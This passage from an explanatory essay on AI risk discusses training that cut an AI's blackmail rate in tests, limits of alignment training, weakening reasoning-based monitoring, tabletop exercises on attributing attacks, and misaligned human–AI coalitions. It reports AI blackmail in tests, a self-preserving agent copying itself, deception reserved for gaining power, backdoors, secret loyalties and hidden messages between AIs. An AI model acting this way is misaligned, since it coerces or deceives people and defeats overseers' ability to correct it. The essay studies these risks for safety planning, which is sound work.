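| None | None | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in scenarios like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, but the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

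The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence that reasons matter, because the AI behaved well in both sets of examples. To produce the better set, the researchers had told the model that wrote the examples to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They then deleted these instructions before training. The examples therefore differed in manner as well as in reasoning. An AI that objects openly to an unfair rule is showing a different way to respond, and the trained model may have learned this along with the reasons. ("Reasoning" here means the explanation that a user would see, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning.)

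The advice examples worked with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the dilemma was the person's and not the AI's. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. Without that step, the subject matter alone lowered the rate of harmful actions only to 19%, barely below the rate with no added training.

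Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the improvement carried over to an older and broader set of automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in audits that the researchers had kept separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases like the test can thus stop a model from misbehaving in the test without fixing most of the underlying problem.

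In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of them described ordinary difficult conversations, with narration that explained what the AI was thinking and why it chose as it did.

For these remedies, the researchers needed to know where Claude's blackmail came from, but not exactly what Claude wanted. Their best guess was a gap in training, which broad ethical training could fill whether the model was protecting itself or its assigned goal. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from cheating for reward when its training tasks encourage cheating. Developers would still have to fix how those tasks are scored.

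### Whether changed training carries over

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less optimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, which include an example of narrow training that generalised poorly. But it suggests that developers can't yet count on repeating the success of the advice examples when they try to correct other behaviours.

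*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results for problems that are easier to measure. In the study, AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents chose methods by how much they improved scores on public safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

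A developer can apparently reduce deception in this way without finding out why a model deceives. But the method depends on a good measure of the failure, and a new or hidden motive may produce behaviour that no public test covers. For example, a model that deceives only when it expects to gain real power might pass every test of everyday honesty both before and after the training.

Diagnosis is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. As investigators learn less from what a model writes, they will have to rely more on examining its internal workings or on safeguards that don't require a diagnosis.

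### Deciding before anyone knows who attacked

Governments may have to act before investigators have identified either the attacker or the motive. RAND has rehearsed this situation in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants had to recommend a government response while acting as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the most senior security officials below the president. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used a similar method, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing members of a Cabinet.

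Suppose that such a committee learns that hospital computers are failing across the country. The cause could be a foreign state, a gang of extortionists or an AI system acting on its own. Some decisions can go ahead immediately, and others depend on the answer:

| Decision | What the committee needs to know first |
|---|---|
| Send ambulances elsewhere and restore the backups | Nothing about the attacker |
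| Impose sanctions or retaliate | Who attacked, with enough proof to convince allies |
| Negotiate or pay | Who attacked and what they want |
| Ask a rival state for help | Whether that state is the attacker or another victim |
| Shut down data centres | Whether an AI system is running there without human control |

Blaming the wrong party could cause further harm. If the committee blames a rival state for what an AI system did by itself, it may start a conflict with the country whose help it most needs. If it blames the AI system for a state's attack, it may switch off computers that the hospitals need to recover while the attackers continue their attack.

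Even correctly identifying who caused the harm may not be enough to choose a safeguard. A state that attacked hospitals to force a concession might stop if it got one, but a state that attacked them to distract from an invasion would use the negotiations to gain time. An AI system trying to finish an assigned task might stop if its operators cancelled the task, but one trying to survive would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere first.

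The committee has the most freedom when the country can withstand the damage while investigators work. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for broader reasons that countries should make resilience central to their AI strategy. In Jackson's view, what a country gains from AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption that spreads from one system to another. A hospital that can run on paper records for two weeks is better prepared for all of these, and it gives officials that time to find out whom they are dealing with.

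### Torres's doomsday button

Some harms have no hostile motive for investigators to find. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, illustrates the danger of accidents with a planet of ten billion people, of whom only 500 have a button that would destroy civilisation. None of them wants to press it, but each has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake in any decade. The chance that at least one of them does is

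1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Removing everyone with hostile intentions would not lower this figure, since none of the 500 have such intentions. Torres notes that making people more moral would probably not reduce errors either, although some studies link higher intelligence with fewer accidents.

Safeguards that limit opportunity do much better. If only ten people had buttons, the chance of disaster would be about 9.6% per decade. Alternatively, the 500 could work in 250 pairs, with a button that works only if both partners make the mistake. Even if the two mistakes could happen at any time in the same decade, the chance would be

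1 − (1 − 0.01²)²⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

Both the 99% figure and the benefit of working in pairs depend on people making mistakes independently. But Torres's examples of near-disasters include instrument failures, which can mislead many people at once. In the extreme case, a single false alarm would make all 500 people press their buttons. If that alarm had a 1% chance of occurring per decade, the chance of disaster would also be only 1% per decade, but pairing people would not reduce it, because both partners would see the same alarm. Planners would need a second, separate warning system. The choice of safeguard therefore depends on why people would act, even when nobody means any harm.

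### Harms that build up without a culprit

Structural harms can be harder to prevent than accidents because there may be no single action to guard against. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how AI could cause several distinct, moderate harms that make one another much worse and together destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and assumes that no single AI system or government comes to dominate the world.

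The second claim means that the combined harm is much larger than the sum of the separate harms. Suppose ransomware alone would cause forty deaths in the hospital network, and a fault in an AI system for scheduling ambulances would alone cause ten. If both happened in the same week, ambulances might take patients to hospitals that couldn't treat them, and ninety people might die. The combination would cause forty of those deaths, and an investigator would not have predicted them even with a perfect understanding of the extortionists' motive.

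Martin uses the name "Decay" for scenarios in which society becomes more fragile without a single destructive war or takeover. In one, a hacker collective retaliates for a cyberattack by releasing a virus against a country's financial system. The virus spreads through connected AI systems to hospitals, shops and armed forces around the world, far beyond what retaliation required. The motive explains the first target, but how far the damage spreads depends on how many systems share the same weaknesses. Planners can limit the spread by keeping essential systems separate.

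Martin rates Decay as highly plausible but less severe than war, because it has no obvious route to an existential catastrophe except through the spread of dangerous weapons. Martin makes clear that these ratings are first impressions. Bales argues, partly in reply to this kind of reassurance, that harms which each seem survivable could be much worse together.

Motives matter even when a harm has no culprit. Bales points out that companies might use an AI system that makes more mistakes than people do because it is cheaper. Their motive is to save money, which is neither hostile nor secret. A regulator who made companies pay for the resulting accidents would reduce their expected gain, just as a ban on ransom payments reduces an extortionist's. Planners dealing with structural harms therefore need to understand the ordinary motives of many people, which a scenario that includes only villains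 leaves out.

### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

If human attackers and AI systems often call for the same safeguards, planners might not need to separate them. Ngo proposes replacing the distinction between misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a company that breaks the law. Ngo argues that as AI systems become more independent, people will misuse them by telling them to do something harmful on their own. After that instruction, events may look the same as if the system had chosen the goal itself.

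Much of the technical work would also be the same. Developers need similar tools to monitor users and AI systems. A model with a backdoor and a model that is waiting for a chance to betray its developers both behave well until some input changes their behaviour, so detecting them is a similar problem. An AI system that sent another a hidden message that made it misbehave would be doing much the same thing as a person who gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

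Banerjee and Aarne propose the same four defences against states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI, which supports this part of the argument. Their example of a company executive who gives a powerful model a secret loyalty also fits Ngo's definition well. The executive and the model would be seeking power together, and an outsider might never find out which of them was making the decisions.

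The hospital cases fit the definition less well. The extortionists want to pay gambling debts and the dismissed employee wants to disgrace the IT director, so neither is trying to seize power in any ordinary sense. The AI agent that confused two servers isn't trying to do anything wrong. Only the self-preserving agent, and perhaps the opponents of animal research, come close to meeting the definition. Planners who adopted Ngo's category would still need others for mistakes, personal attacks and crimes committed for money.

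Ngo's example of biological weapons also shows that planners need to know more about a coalition than whether it is misaligned, because the best policy on publishing model weights may differ for terrorists and states. Ngo accepts this and suggests sorting coalitions by size. Small groups become more dangerous when capable AI spreads widely, and large ones do when a few organisations control it. The distinction is useful for policy, but it doesn't identify who inside the coalition has to be stopped.

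Once investigators have discovered a coalition, the right safeguard depends on where its motive came from. If an executive planted a secret loyalty in the model, the company can retrain it, but an executive who stays in the job can plant another. If the goal emerged during training, dismissing the executive won't remove it. Checking the training data might reveal what an executive added, but if the goal came from faulty scoring, there may be no poisoned data to find.
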